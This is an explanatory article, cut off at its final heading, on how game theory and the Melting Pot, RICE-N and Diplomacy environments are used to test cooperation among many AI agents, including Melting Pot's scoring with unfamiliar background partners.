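# Melting Pot, RICE-N and Diplomacy as tests of cooperation among many AI agents

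## Cooperation in two-player games, and the terms needed for larger ones

Cooperative AI is a branch of AI research that studies problems of cooperation, in which several parties could all be better off but cannot easily get there. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) defines it broadly, as AI research that tries to help individuals, human or machine, find ways to improve their joint welfare. *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* (2022) defines it more narrowly, around artificial learners that achieve high joint welfare in social dilemmas, where the choice that benefits the individual harms the group. The field takes the parties' preferences as given and mostly studies parties with separate aims who have to deal with one another. Whether a machine's aims match its owner's is a question for alignment research.

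Melting Pot is a suite of small simulated worlds for two to sixteen players. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, 2021) built it to test how trained agents perform with partners they have never met. Trivedi, Khan and colleagues (*Melting Pot Contest*, 2024) chose it for a public competition because researchers had lacked a general way to compare how well learning agents cooperate when their interests partly conflict.

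RICE-N simulates the world's climate and economy as a set of regions that produce goods, emit carbon and negotiate. It appeals to researchers in the field because the regions must reach climate agreements without a central authority. Zhang, Williams and colleagues (2025) use it in *AI for Global Climate Cooperation* to compare negotiation rules.

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players, each controlling a European power at the start of the twentieth century, fight over 34 supply centres. They write their orders in secret, and all the orders take effect at once. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (Anthony, Eccles and colleagues, 2020) reports that the designer meant no player to be able to win without help from others, so players need allies they cannot fully trust.

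Melting Pot, RICE-N and Diplomacy are quite different from the games in which much of the theory of cooperation developed. Those games have two players with two choices each, so a table with four cells shows every possible outcome.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

In a matrix game, each player picks an action, either once or in repeated rounds, and a table gives the payoffs. The best known is the Prisoner's Dilemma, usually credited to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players, Row and Column, each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each cell below lists Row's payoff first.

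| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Row defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 by cooperating and 4 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 1 by defecting. Row does one point better by defecting in either case, and because the table is symmetric, so does Column. Both therefore defect and get 1 each, when both could have had 3 by cooperating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out that each player needs to know only its own payoffs for this argument to work.

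These numbers can be read as a game in which each player starts with 1 point and can cooperate by giving up that point so that the other receives 3. A player who plays only once has no selfish reason to cooperate.

Repeating the game can make cooperation the better choice for Row. Suppose that after every round there is a probability *p* of another, and that Column plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying Row's previous move. If Row defects, it saves 1 point now but loses the 3 points Column would have given it in the next round, if there is one. The expected loss is 3*p*, so Row gains by defecting only when *p* is below one third.

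The totals for whole games agree with this. Against tit-for-tat, a player who always cooperates expects

3 + 3*p* + 3*p*² + … = 3 / (1 − *p*),

and a player who always defects expects

4 + *p* + *p*² + … = 4 + *p* / (1 − *p*).

The first sum is at least as large as the second whenever *p* ≥ 1/3. With *p* = 0.9, which gives an average of ten rounds, steady cooperation earns 30 points and steady defection 13. A player who alternates, defecting in odd rounds and cooperating in even ones, earns 4 / (1 − *p*²), or about 21. Row cooperates because Column's next move depends on Row's current one, not because of any promise or goodwill.

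The argument requires that the players not know which round is the last. If they do know, nothing they do in that round can affect later play, so both defect. They then have no reason to cooperate in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. People do not seem to play that way. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play one hundred rounds, a number fixed in advance, and the pair did not defect in every round.

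### Many equilibria

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing its own strategy while the others keep theirs. In the single-round Prisoner's Dilemma, the only Nash equilibrium is mutual defection. In the repeated game with *p* of at least one third, two players who both use tit-for-tat are also in equilibrium.

Two players who always defect are also in equilibrium, because neither can gain by cooperating with a partner who will never cooperate in return. At *p* = 0.9, they earn 10 points each over the game, compared with 30 each for a tit-for-tat pair. Many other equilibria are possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of the folk theorem for indefinitely repeated play, if players care enough about later rounds, then for any fraction from zero to one there is an equilibrium in which they cooperate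 with each other in that share of the rounds. Repetition therefore makes cooperation possible, but the theory does not show that self-interested players will end up cooperating.

Tit-for-tat also has weaknesses. If one of two tit-for-tat players defects by mistake, the other copies the defection in the next round, the first copies it back, and they keep alternating between scores of 4 and 0. Each then averages 2 a round instead of 3. Tit-for-tat's reputation comes largely from the political scientist Robert Axelrod, who in the early 1980s invited researchers to submit programs for the repeated game and had every program play every other. Tit-for-tat won that tournament and a second one with sixty-three entries, all from people who knew the first result. But it came fourteenth out of fifty in a tournament about twenty years later that closely followed Axelrod's set-up. No strategy for this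 game is best against every set of opponents, because its score depends on which other strategies it plays.

### Trust and convention

In the Stag Hunt, unlike the Prisoner's Dilemma, neither player gains by letting down a partner who cooperates, but cooperation can still fail if the players doubt each other. Two hunters each choose between stag and hare. Catching the stag takes both of them and is worth 4 to each. A hunter can catch a hare alone, which is worth 3. A hunter who hunts stag while the other hunts hare gets 0. Both hunting stag is an equilibrium, and so is both hunting hare. A hunter who thinks the other will hunt stag with probability *q* expects 4*q* from the stag, which is more than the hare's 3 only if *q* exceeds three quarters. The hunters therefore need enough trust in each other to cooperate.

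In a pure coordination game, the players also have no reason to mislead each other. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each keeps left or right. They get 1 each if they choose the same side and 0 if they do not. Both sides are equally good, so the drivers need a convention, and skill cannot replace it. An excellent driver who has only driven in Britain, where people keep left, is still a hazard at first in France, where they keep right.

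### Common and conflicting interests

The drivers are playing a common-interest game, in which whatever is better for one player is better for all. In a zero-sum game, the players' gains and losses always cancel out, so when there are only two players, as in chess or Go, they have nothing to cooperate about. Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, in which the players' interests partly agree and partly conflict. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are examples, and *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* puts most real-world interactions in this category too. Dafoe and colleagues similarly point out that, of the 144 two-player, two-choice games that differ in how the players rank the outcomes, the overwhelming majority contain some common interest.

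With three or more players, a game can be both zero-sum and mixed-motive. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) reasonably describes Diplomacy as zero-sum, since the number of supply centres is fixed and each one a power gains is one that another power held or could have taken. Yet France and Germany can both gain by taking centres from Russia. Dafoe and colleagues observe that a third player usually gives at least one pair a reason to cooperate, if only against the third. Diplomacy is therefore a mixed-motive game for any two of its players, even though the seven cannot gain as a group. An alliance in Diplomacy benefits its members at the expense of other players, unlike mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where both players gain and there is no one else to lose.

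AI research has nonetheless given much of its attention to two-player zero-sum games, with some reason. A computer can solve such a game in a reasonable time if the game is small enough to write out as a table. A player who follows the solution is guaranteed to do no worse than a known amount on average, whatever the opponent does. If there are several solutions, they are interchangeable, so one player's half of one works with the other player's half of another. The driving game lacks this property. "Both left" and "both right" are each equilibria, but a driver following the first will collide with a driver following the second. Zero-sum games are also easy to score, because it is enough to know who won. In a mixed-motive game, a high score may mean that a player cooperated well or that it exploited another player, and telling which requires further evidence.

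### Games that unfold over time

A payoff table cannot represent a map, a river to clean, or a stock of fish or carbon that today's choices run down. The standard way to add such things is the Markov game, which is played over many steps in a changing world. At each step, the world is in some state *s*, and each of *N* players sees all or part of it and chooses an action *aᵢ*. The combined actions (*a*₁, …, *a*_N), sometimes with an element of chance, determine the next state, and player *i* receives a reward *Rᵢ* that depends on the state and on what everyone did. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) writes RICE-N in this form, with one player for each region and five years to a step. Some Markov games share the problem in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where all do better if all cooperate, yet an individual can gain by defecting or has reason to fear being exploited. Researchers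 call these games sequential social dilemmas.

An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions from what it has observed so far. Tit-for-tat is a very short policy. In the Melting Pot worlds, an agent needs a policy that uses a long history of small, partial views of its surroundings to choose where to walk and what to do there. Leibo and colleagues define a policy as giving probabilities for the possible actions, so the same history can lead to different moves.

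Agents usually learn such policies through reinforcement learning. They try actions, receive rewards, and shift their policies towards the actions that brought more reward. When several agents learn at once, each is part of the others' environment, which keeps changing as they learn. Two programs learning the driving game from scratch might begin at random, drift to the left after a few lucky meetings, and then stay there because neither gains by switching alone. Another run with the same programs could settle on the right. Leibo and colleagues note that, as a result, a policy that works well with a fixed set of partners can become useless when the partners change.

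An agent's partners in training are very often copies of itself. Self-play means training agents against such copies or against others trained in the same run. In *No Press Diplomacy*, Paquette, Lu and colleagues (2019) first trained a neural network to imitate human Diplomacy players, then had it issue the orders for all seven powers and learn from all seven results. Self-play takes few resources and supplies evenly matched opponents, but it also means that the network playing France has only trained with a Germany controlled by the same network.

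A language-model agent is a large language model that reads a description of the game and replies with an action or a message, usually without having been trained on the game. Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built software that lets ordinary language models play Diplomacy with negotiation in this way, without specialised training. They found that larger models did best, but smaller ones still played adequately. How such a model handles promises and alliances comes from its general training and the instructions it is given.

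### From the table to the larger world

Melting Pot includes a version of the Prisoner's Dilemma in which eight players walk around collecting items that represent cooperation or defection. When two players interact, the items they carry determine their payoffs according to the payoff table. Each encounter has the same incentives as the standard game, but players must also find the items, watch what others are collecting and decide whom to approach.

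Paquette and colleagues wrote in 2019 that researchers had produced reciprocity between learning agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and somewhat more complex games, but mostly in simple settings. They considered it an open question whether the same methods could scale to a game like Diplomacy. The number of agents may itself matter. Trivedi and colleagues give the example of a shared resource that one greedy agent in a large group can overuse without much harm, but that many greedy agents will ruin. It is therefore unclear how much success in a two-player matrix game can tell us about the behaviour of many agents in a more complex environment.

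## What many-player environments add to a payoff table

A payoff table is the smallest kind of Markov game. It has a single state, both players can see all of it, and each has one move for cooperating and one for defecting. Melting Pot, RICE-N and Diplomacy drop most of these simplifications, so players need new abilities to cooperate.

### Cooperation as a course of action

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player cooperates by choosing the move called "cooperate", but no action in a simulated world has that label. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) argued in *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* that cooperation is a property of whole policies and often a matter of degree. They added that a player in these worlds can often see what the other is starting to do and respond, while players in a matrix game move simultaneously.

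They built two games to show why this matters. In Gathering, two players collect apples worth 1 point each, which grow back after a delay. Each player also has a beam, and two hits remove the other player for a while. Hitting the other player earns no points, so the only reason to do it is to have the apples to oneself. A player who rarely fires is cooperating, and one who fires often is defecting. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either touches it, every wolf within a certain distance receives a reward, which is larger if both are there. The wolves can cooperate by meeting first and hunting together, or by having one find the prey and wait for the other.

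Both games can have the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma, but they demand different skills. In Gathering, picking apples peacefully requires little attention to the other player, while defecting requires learning to hit a moving target. In Wolfpack, hunting together is harder than hunting alone. Learning agents with larger neural networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack, a difference the payoff table gives no reason to expect.

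### When a Markov game is a social dilemma

Since policies carry no labels, researchers have to decide which ones count as cooperative. Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues choose a measure of behaviour, such as how often a player fires, and set two thresholds. Policies below the lower threshold are cooperative, those above the upper one are defecting, and those in between are neither. They then let pairs of policies play whole games and average the rewards. This gives four numbers:

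- *R*, the return to each of two cooperators
- *P*, the return to each of two defectors
- *S*, the return to a cooperator whose partner defects
- *T*, the return to a defector whose partner cooperates

The game is a sequential social dilemma if, from at least some starting states, these numbers satisfy four conditions:

1. *R* > *P*, so both players prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection.
2. *R* > *S*, so a player prefers mutual cooperation to being exploited.
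3. 2*R* > *T* + *S*, so the players cannot do better by taking turns to exploit each other.
4. *T* > *R*, which is called greed, or *P* > *S*, which is called fear, or both.

The Prisoner's Dilemma described earlier has *R* = 3, *P* = 1, *S* = 0 and *T* = 4, so it contains both greed and fear. If *T* were 7, it would fail the third condition, because two players who took turns defecting would average 3.5 each. The Stag Hunt contains only fear, since a hunter gains nothing by abandoning a partner who is hunting the stag. Chicken contains only greed. In a typical version, two cooperators get 3 each, two defectors get 0 each, and a lone defector gets 4 while the other player gets 1. A player facing a defector therefore does better by cooperating.

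Most versions of Gathering that met the conditions were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Wolfpack produced all three games, depending on the size of the group reward and how close the wolves had to be to earn it. These results depend on the thresholds the researchers used to count a policy as cooperative, and other thresholds could give a different payoff table.

### More than two players

A payoff table for eight players with two options each would need 2⁸ = 256 cells, each with eight payoffs. If the players are interchangeable, however, a player's payoff depends only on its own choice and how many of the others cooperate. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses this to extend the definition to any number of players.

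Suppose there are *N* players, and *k* is the number of *other* players who cooperate, from 0 to *N* − 1. Let *C*(*k*) be the average return to a player who cooperates and *D*(*k*) the average return to one who defects. The game is a sequential social dilemma if:

1. *C*(*N* − 1) > *D*(0), so everyone does better if all cooperate than if all defect.
2. *C*(*N* − 1) > *C*(0), so a cooperator does better among cooperators than among defectors.
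3. *D*(*k*) > *C*(*k*) when *k* is small enough (fear), or when *k* is large enough (greed), or both.

With two players, *C*(1), *D*(0), *C*(0) and *D*(1) are *R*, *P*, *S* and *T*. The number in parentheses sometimes includes all cooperators in the paper's notation and sometimes leaves out the player receiving the payoff. The conditions here always leave that player out. This version of the definition doesn't require mutual cooperation to give a higher average payoff than taking turns cooperating and defecting.

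A Schelling diagram, named after the economist Thomas Schelling, plots *C*(*k*) and *D*(*k*) against *k*. Suppose each of five players can give up 2 points to produce 5, which all five share equally. Each contribution gives everyone 1 point, including the contributor, so *C*(*k*) = *k* − 1 and *D*(*k*) = *k*.

| Other players who cooperate (*k*) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Return from cooperating, *C*(*k*)** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
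| **Return from defecting, *D*(*k*)** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

A player gains 1 point by free riding, whatever the others do. But if everyone free rides, they all get 0, when they could have had 3 each.

The diagram also shows where self-interested players are likely to end up. Wherever the defectors' line is higher, a cooperator gains by switching, so the number of cooperators tends to fall, in this example to zero. In the Stag Hunt, the return from cooperating rises from 0 to 4 while the return from defecting stays at 3, so the lines cross and there is an equilibrium at each end. The crossing point is three quarters of the way along, which matches the 75% confidence a hunter needs in its partner.

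The number of players who must cooperate before they benefit also matters. In the five-player example, everyone gets 0 points if nobody contributes. Two contributors still get 0 each, but three get 1 each, although the two free riders get 3 each.

In a simulated world, researchers have to estimate the two lines by experiment. Hughes and colleagues did this for early five-player versions of two Melting Pot worlds, Clean Up and Commons Harvest. Players have a river to keep clean in Clean Up and an orchard they can strip bare in Commons Harvest. The researchers changed the worlds to make some agents cooperate and others defect. For example, they made some agents unable to clean the river and gave the others a small reward for the group's success. Both worlds turned out to be social dilemmas, at least for the policies this training produced. Both are also intertemporal, meaning that defection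 brings the most reward in the short term and does its harm later.

A larger group also makes it harder to retaliate against a single defector. Tit-for-tat works because a player who stops cooperating hurts only the partner who defected, whereas a player who stops cleaning a shared river also hurts the others who were cleaning it. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a beam that takes 50 points from its target and 1 from its user, so that agents could punish a free rider without harming the rest of the group.

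### Partial views and unknown rules

Tit-for-tat also requires each player to know what the other just did. In most Melting Pot worlds, an agent sees only nine rows of squares ahead of it, one behind and five columns to either side. It may find an orchard bare without having seen which agent stripped it. In Diplomacy, everyone can see the whole board, and only the orders are secret.

Players of a matrix game usually know the payoffs, but agents in Melting Pot have to learn the rules from what they see and the rewards they receive. Externality Mushrooms, a game in the expanded suite that Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2022) describe in *Melting Pot 2.0*, shows how hard that can be. Red mushrooms reward only the player who eats them. Green ones give 2 points, which all the players share. Blue ones grow back only when someone eats a blue one. Eating one gives 3 points, which everyone *except*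 the eater shares, and leaves the eater unable to move for ten steps, so it looks like a waste of time to an agent learning by trial and error.

A trained agent may therefore fail to cooperate because it has never discovered that its actions help others. A language-model agent that reads a description of the game's rules has less to discover, so it may do better than a trained agent without being any more willing to cooperate.

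### Damage that lasts

Two players who have defected for twenty rounds of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma can still cooperate in the next round and get 3 points each. Some environments do not allow such a recovery. In Factory of the Commons, a Melting Pot 2.0 game, three players share a limited supply of blue cubes. One machine turns a cube into an apple and a new cube, and another turns a cube into two apples. If one cube is left, the first machine can go on producing apples for the rest of the game, while the second produces two apples and uses up the cube, so no one can make any more.

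In the Territory games, a player can permanently destroy resources that others have claimed, or remove a rival until the end of the episode. Carbon builds up in RICE-N's atmosphere, and a power that loses all its units and centres in Diplomacy is out of the game. Because these effects last, an agent cannot safely test whether others will tolerate defection, though it could in a repeated matrix game against a forgiving opponent.

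### Unequal roles

When players have different positions, an average can hide that cooperation is good for one and bad for another. *Fairness over Equality* (2026) therefore states the conditions separately for each player. For example, both must prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, even if one gains much more from it. A Schelling diagram for such a game needs separate lines for each player.

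The first edition of Melting Pot fully supported only games in which all players had the same kinds of observations and actions. Agapiou and colleagues added roles that can change both. In their Fruit Market, apple farmers are better at harvesting apples but get more reward from eating bananas, and banana farmers are the opposite, which gives them a reason to trade. In Bach or Stravinsky, the difference between roles causes conflict. Two players must agree on a composer to get anything, but one gets 3 points for Bach and 2 for Stravinsky, and the other gets the reverse.

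### Talk and agreements

Leibo and colleagues acknowledged in their 2021 paper that communication was the largest area of multi-agent research the first Melting Pot left out. The second edition added some simple forms of communication. In Fruit Market, a player can offer a number of apples for a number of bananas. If a nearby player makes the matching offer and both have the fruit, the exchange happens automatically, so neither has to trust the other.

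Gift Refinements does require trust. A player who gives away a raw token loses it, and the recipient gets three better ones. If the recipient gives one back, both are better off, but it doesn't have to. Diplomacy also requires trust, because players can freely break their promises. RICE-N is closer to Fruit Market, since the simulation can enforce the emissions cuts that regions accept. When it does, an agent's compliance doesn't show that it would keep an agreement voluntarily.

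### A Prisoner's Dilemma on a map

Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, the eight-player game mentioned earlier, comes from the 2021 edition of Melting Pot. Players collect green items, which stand for cooperation, and red items, which stand for defection. When one player hits another with a beam, the items they are carrying determine their payoffs. A player with *c* green items and *d* red ones counts as cooperating with probability *c* / (*c* + *d*). Both players then receive their expected payoffs from the table in the previous section.

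Suppose Row has three green items and one red, and Column has one green and three red. Row cooperates with probability 0.75 and Column with probability 0.25.

| Outcome | Probability | Row's payoff | Column's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 | 3 | 3 |
| Only Row cooperates | 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.5625 | 0 | 4 |
| Only Column cooperates | 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.0625 | 4 | 0 |
| Both defect | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 | 1 | 1 |

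Row's expected payoff is

0.1875 × 3 + 0.5625 × 0 + 0.0625 × 4 + 0.1875 × 1 = 1.0,

and the same calculation gives Column 3.0. More generally, a player who cooperates with probability *p* and meets one who cooperates with probability *q* gets 1 − *p* + 3*q*. Full cooperation costs a player 1 point and gives its partner 3, just as in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

The map adds hidden information and a choice of partner to this calculation. Players see only their own inventories, so Row can judge Column only by what it has seen Column collect and how Column has behaved before. Players can also choose whom to approach, and both cooperators and defectors would like to meet cooperators, though defectors gain more from it.

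Collecting items takes time and earns nothing by itself. A player with one green item counts as a full cooperator, but picking up one red item would make it only 50% cooperative, while a player with nine green items would fall only to 90%. Green items can also run out when many players want them, which Agapiou and colleagues note can make it hard to score well by cooperating.

The largest addition is that, after an encounter, the player with the lower payoff loses its items and leaves the game for 200 of the episode's 1,000 steps, while the other stays and keeps its items. Under the payoff formula, the more cooperative player always gets less, so it is the one removed. In the example, Row gets 2 points less than Column and then misses a fifth of the episode. One player is removed even when both cooperate fully, because they get 3 points each and the rules break the tie in favour of whoever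 fired the beam. Cooperating in this version therefore puts a player at a greater disadvantage than the payoff table shows.

The second edition changed these rules. In its eight-player version, both players leave for 50 steps and both inventories reset, so the more cooperative player no longer suffers a special penalty. A defector who meets a cooperator now gets 5 points instead of 4. Everyone also begins with one item of each colour, so a player who collects three green items and no red ones cooperates with probability 0.8. Scores from the two editions are therefore not directly comparable, even though the game has the same name in both.

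### Size and social difficulty

A Prisoner's Dilemma played once has four possible outcomes. In the version played on a map, a player can move in four directions, turn left or right, fire the beam or do nothing. *The Matrix*, the documentation for a port of the two-player version to another software library, lists these eight actions. If eight players have these choices, there are 8⁸ = 16,777,216 possible joint actions at every step. Diplomacy has even more, because each power orders every one of its units. Anthony and colleagues estimate that there are between about 10²¹ and 10⁶⁴ legal combinations of orders in a turn.

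These numbers suggest how much an agent may have to search through or learn, but they do not measure how hard it is to cooperate. Most of the 16.8 million joint actions differ only in who walks or turns which way. Go is also an enormous game, but it is purely competitive.

Melting Pot shows this clearly because it uses the same kind of map with different payoff tables. Stag Hunt in the Matrix also has eight players with the same actions, but a player who trusts its partner has no reason to defect. In the pure coordination version, the players only have to settle on the same colour. Changing the map can have a similar effect. One version of Commons Harvest puts the apples in rooms that a single player can defend, which largely turns a shared orchard into several private ones. The players have the same actions but much less need to restrain themselves for one another's sake.

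A small game can also become harder without more players or choices. In the five-player example above, suppose a contribution of 2 points produces 3 points instead of 5. Each player now gets 0.6 points from each contribution, so a contributor loses a net 1.4 points instead of 1. At least four players must contribute, instead of three, before contributors do better than if nobody had contributed.

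An agent that does badly in a large environment may have failed to cooperate, or it may not have learned to navigate it. One way to tell these apart is to change the payoffs while keeping the map and actions the same. This is harder to do across Melting Pot, RICE-N and Diplomacy because they differ from a matrix game, and from one another, in many ways at once.

| | Two-player matrix game | Melting Pot | RICE-N | Diplomacy |
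|---|---|---|---|---|
| **How players cooperate** | Choose a labelled move | Follow a policy, often for 1,000 steps or more | Limit emissions over many five-year steps | Coordinate orders with allies over many turns |
| **What they see** | The whole game, and past moves if it repeats | Usually a small area around them | Shared climate and economic data, and private data of their own | The whole board, but not the orders others are writing |
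| **Rules** | Players usually know them | Trained agents must discover them | Trained agents learn their effects through experience | Players know them |
| **Number of players** | Two | Two to sixteen | One for each region | Seven |
| **Lasting damage** | None in the standard repeated game | Possible in some worlds | Carbon builds up | Players can be out for good |
| **Roles** | Often identical | Identical in many worlds, different in others | Regions have different economies | Powers start in different positions |
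| **Talk and agreements** | None in the standard game | None in the first edition; trade offers and votes in parts of the second | Negotiated commitments that the simulation can enforce | None in no-press; promises that players can break in press |
| **Joint actions at one step** | 4 | About 16.8 million in Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix | Depends on the number of regions and their options | About 10²¹ to 10⁶⁴ |

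## How Melting Pot tests agents with unfamiliar partners

Agents that learn together in a Melting Pot world adapt to one another's habits, so if they do well as a group, they may have learned to cooperate in general or only with those particular partners. Leibo and colleagues built the suite to distinguish these cases by giving trained agents new partners in a world they already know. Doing well under those conditions is called social generalization.

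Other branches of machine learning routinely make a similar check. For example, researchers train an image classifier on one set of photographs and test it on new ones. The equivalent for agents in a simulated world would be to test them in new worlds, but building each world takes about as much work as making a computer game. When several agents share a world, researchers can create a new test with less work by replacing an agent's partners in an existing game.

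A self-driving car has to cope with changes in the weather and in how other drivers behave. *Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021), which announced the suite, argues that researchers have studied the second, social kind of change much less than the first. The manufacturer also doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority of the traffic or most of it, so the cars have to drive well in both cases.

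### From training to a score

The map, objects and rules of a Melting Pot game make up its physical part, called the *substrate*. Researchers testing a learning method may train agents on the substrate for as long as they like and in any way they like, except with the partners the agents will meet in the test. During training, they may even show each agent what the others see and earn, although the agents won't have that information later.

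Training produces a *focal population*, a set of policies from which the test draws its players. In their own experiments, Leibo and colleagues trained one agent per player slot, each for a billion steps.

The policies then stay fixed, so an agent cannot learn anything new from the test. It can still react to what happens within an episode. For example, if it sees that nobody is cleaning the river, it can go and clean, provided it learned to do so in training.

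The test mixes the focal agents with a *background population*, a group of agents they have never met. A *scenario* is a substrate together with a background population and a fixed number of places for each group. The main score is the *focal per-capita return*, the average total reward of the agents under test:

focal per-capita return = (1/*m*) × (*c*₁E[*R*₁] + *c*₂E[*R*₂] + … + *c*_N E[*R*_N])

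*N* is the number of players and *m* is the number of focal players. *cᵢ* is 1 if player *i* is focal and 0 if it is a background player, so the sum includes only focal players. E[*Rᵢ*] is player *i*'s expected total reward over an episode, averaged over chance events and the random draw of policies.

Suppose we run the same test on two focal populations, A and B. In each run, four agents from the focal population share a world with three background agents. The rewards below are invented.

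| | Focal players' rewards | Background players' rewards | Focal per-capita return | Total for all seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Population A** | 20, 30, 40, 50 | 80, 90, 100 | 140 / 4 = 35 | 410 |
| **Population B** | 40, 40, 50, 50 | 0, 5, 10 | 180 / 4 = 45 | 195 |

Population B has the higher score, but it might have achieved this by using its beam to keep the background agents away from the food, which more than halved the seven players' combined earnings. Agapiou and colleagues explain that combined earnings would not work as the main score because some Melting Pot games are zero-sum, so the total is always zero.

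Leibo and colleagues therefore proposed two secondary measures. One is the background players' average reward, which is 90 with population A and 5 with population B. They suggest that it gives some indication of how the trained agents might affect people. The other measures how equally the background players share their rewards:

*Q* = 1 − (sum of |*rᵢ* − *rⱼ*| over all ordered pairs) / (2*m* × sum of all *rᵢ*)

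In this formula, *m* is the number of background players and *rᵢ* is the reward of background player *i*, with negative rewards counted as zero. For population A the differences add up to 80, so *Q* = 1 − 80/1,620, or about 0.95. For population B they add up to 40, so *Q* = 1 − 40/90, or about 0.56. The paper describes *Q* as 0 when one player gets everything, but the formula gives 1/*m* in that case. This is a third for three players and gets close to 0 only in large groups.

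Equality means little without the average. If population B had left each background player exactly 5 points, *Q* would be a perfect 1.

### Residents, visitors and copies

In *resident* mode, the focal agents outnumber the background agents. These scenarios mostly test whether a population keeps cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents join it. In one Clean Up scenario, four focal agents share the river and orchard with three agents that eat apples and never clean. If the focal agents stop cleaning too, their cooperation depended on everyone taking part.

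A good resident score doesn't always require cooperation with strangers. One scenario in version 2.0 starts with two focal agents inside an orchard that has two entrances. They do best when each guards one entrance to keep the background agents out, so each needs to cooperate only with a partner it trained with.

In *visitor* mode, the background agents are the majority, and the focal agents have to work out the majority's conventions. In the 2021 version of the pure coordination game, where players have to settle on one colour, a single focal agent joins seven background agents that all collect the same one. There is a separate scenario for each of the three colours. An agent that always collects the same colour will do well in one scenario and badly in the other two, which would show that it had learned one convention but not how to recognise others.

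An agent sometimes does best by exploiting unfamiliar partners. In one scenario from the 2021 version of Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix, a single focal agent joins seven agents that always cooperate, and it gets the most reward by defecting. In another, the seven other agents stop cooperating for good once partners have defected on them twice, so the focal agent does best to cooperate until the episode is nearly over. High scores in both scenarios would show that an agent can judge its partners, which is useful for cooperation but also for taking advantage of people.

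The 2021 suite also has scenarios with equal numbers of focal and background agents, and a *universalization* mode with no background agents. Every player in this mode runs a copy of one policy drawn from the focal population, which shows what happens when everyone behaves the same way. In Clean Up, an agent that never cleans fails this test because the group soon runs out of apples, and one that always cleans fails because nobody eats the apples.

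Developers could easily run this last test during training, since it requires no outside agents. Leibo and colleagues acknowledged that it would then no longer test generalization, but kept it as a way to diagnose failures. Agapiou and colleagues describe only resident and visitor modes for the version 2.0 protocol, and Google DeepMind's project page no longer lists universalization among the things the suite measures.

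### Why a fixed division of labour scores badly

The test draws a policy for each focal place independently, so the people who trained the population can't choose which of its agents will appear together. Suppose seven agents learn Clean Up together, and two become full-time cleaners while the other five only eat. All seven play in every training episode, so there are always two cleaners and the arrangement works well.

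When this population is used in the scenario with four focal agents and three free riders, each focal place has a 2/7 chance of going to a cleaner. The chance that none of the four is a cleaner is (5/7)⁴, or about 26%, and in those episodes the river stays dirty. Universalization is harsher, because it produces a group of seven eaters five times out of seven and a group of seven cleaners the rest of the time.

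In Agapiou and colleagues' experiments, each agent could fill at most one place in a training episode but several places in a test episode.

Leibo and colleagues chose this rule because they wanted populations of generalists. Agents can still divide the work if they choose roles during the test, for example by going to the river when few others are there. But specialists are often efficient, and a football team with a permanent goalkeeper is still cooperating. A population of specialists may get a low score because it had no substitutes.

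Version 2.0 allows policies to specialize when a game gives players different roles. A population supplies policies for each role, and the test fills each player slot with a policy trained for that role. In the Fruit Market game, for example, a policy trained as an apple farmer never has to play as a banana farmer.

### How the designers make the strangers

The background agents are also trained with reinforcement learning, but their designers choose a behaviour first and then look for rewards that will produce it. They can base these rewards on events the simulation records, such as one player hitting another with a beam or eating an apple. To get an agent that cleans the river, they can reward it for cleaning. That agent has a much easier task than a focal agent, which sees only the pixels around it and earns points only for apples.

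In the substrate Commons Harvest: Partnership, each orchard has two entrances. Leibo and colleagues wanted partners that would guard one entrance and leave the apples on the other side alone, but they knew from earlier work that agents rarely learn to trust each other in this way. They therefore used a less direct method, laying a line of invisible tiles down the middle of each orchard and penalising the background agents for crossing it during training. The agents learned not to cross the line, and each defended and looked after its own half. To a focal agent, a background agent trained this way looks like a trustworthy partner, although it has learned nothing general about trust.

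Some behaviours are too complicated to train with a single reward, so the designers use a method they call a *puppet*. They train one neural network to pursue several simple goals, switching the goal at random intervals and rewarding the network for pursuing the current one. Then they write a short program that sets the goal according to what happens in the game.

One of the puppets in Clean Up cleans when enough other players are cleaning and eats otherwise. Its network can do either on command, and a program chooses which. The threshold is one other cleaner in the 2021 version and two for the standard form of this agent in version 2.0. The puppet's strategy loosely resembles tit-for-tat, but it responds to how many players are contributing rather than to what one partner did.

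The background agents have to behave as intended even with focal agents created after them. Leibo and colleagues therefore trained at least some background agents alongside agents likely to resemble future focal agents. They then watched each candidate play 10 to 30 episodes with other fixed agents, some familiar and some not, and rejected any that did not behave as intended.

Background agents need not be skilful. In version 2.0's kitchen games, the focal agent may work with a competent chef, a copy of that chef from earlier in its training, or a chef that never moves.

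### Clean Up

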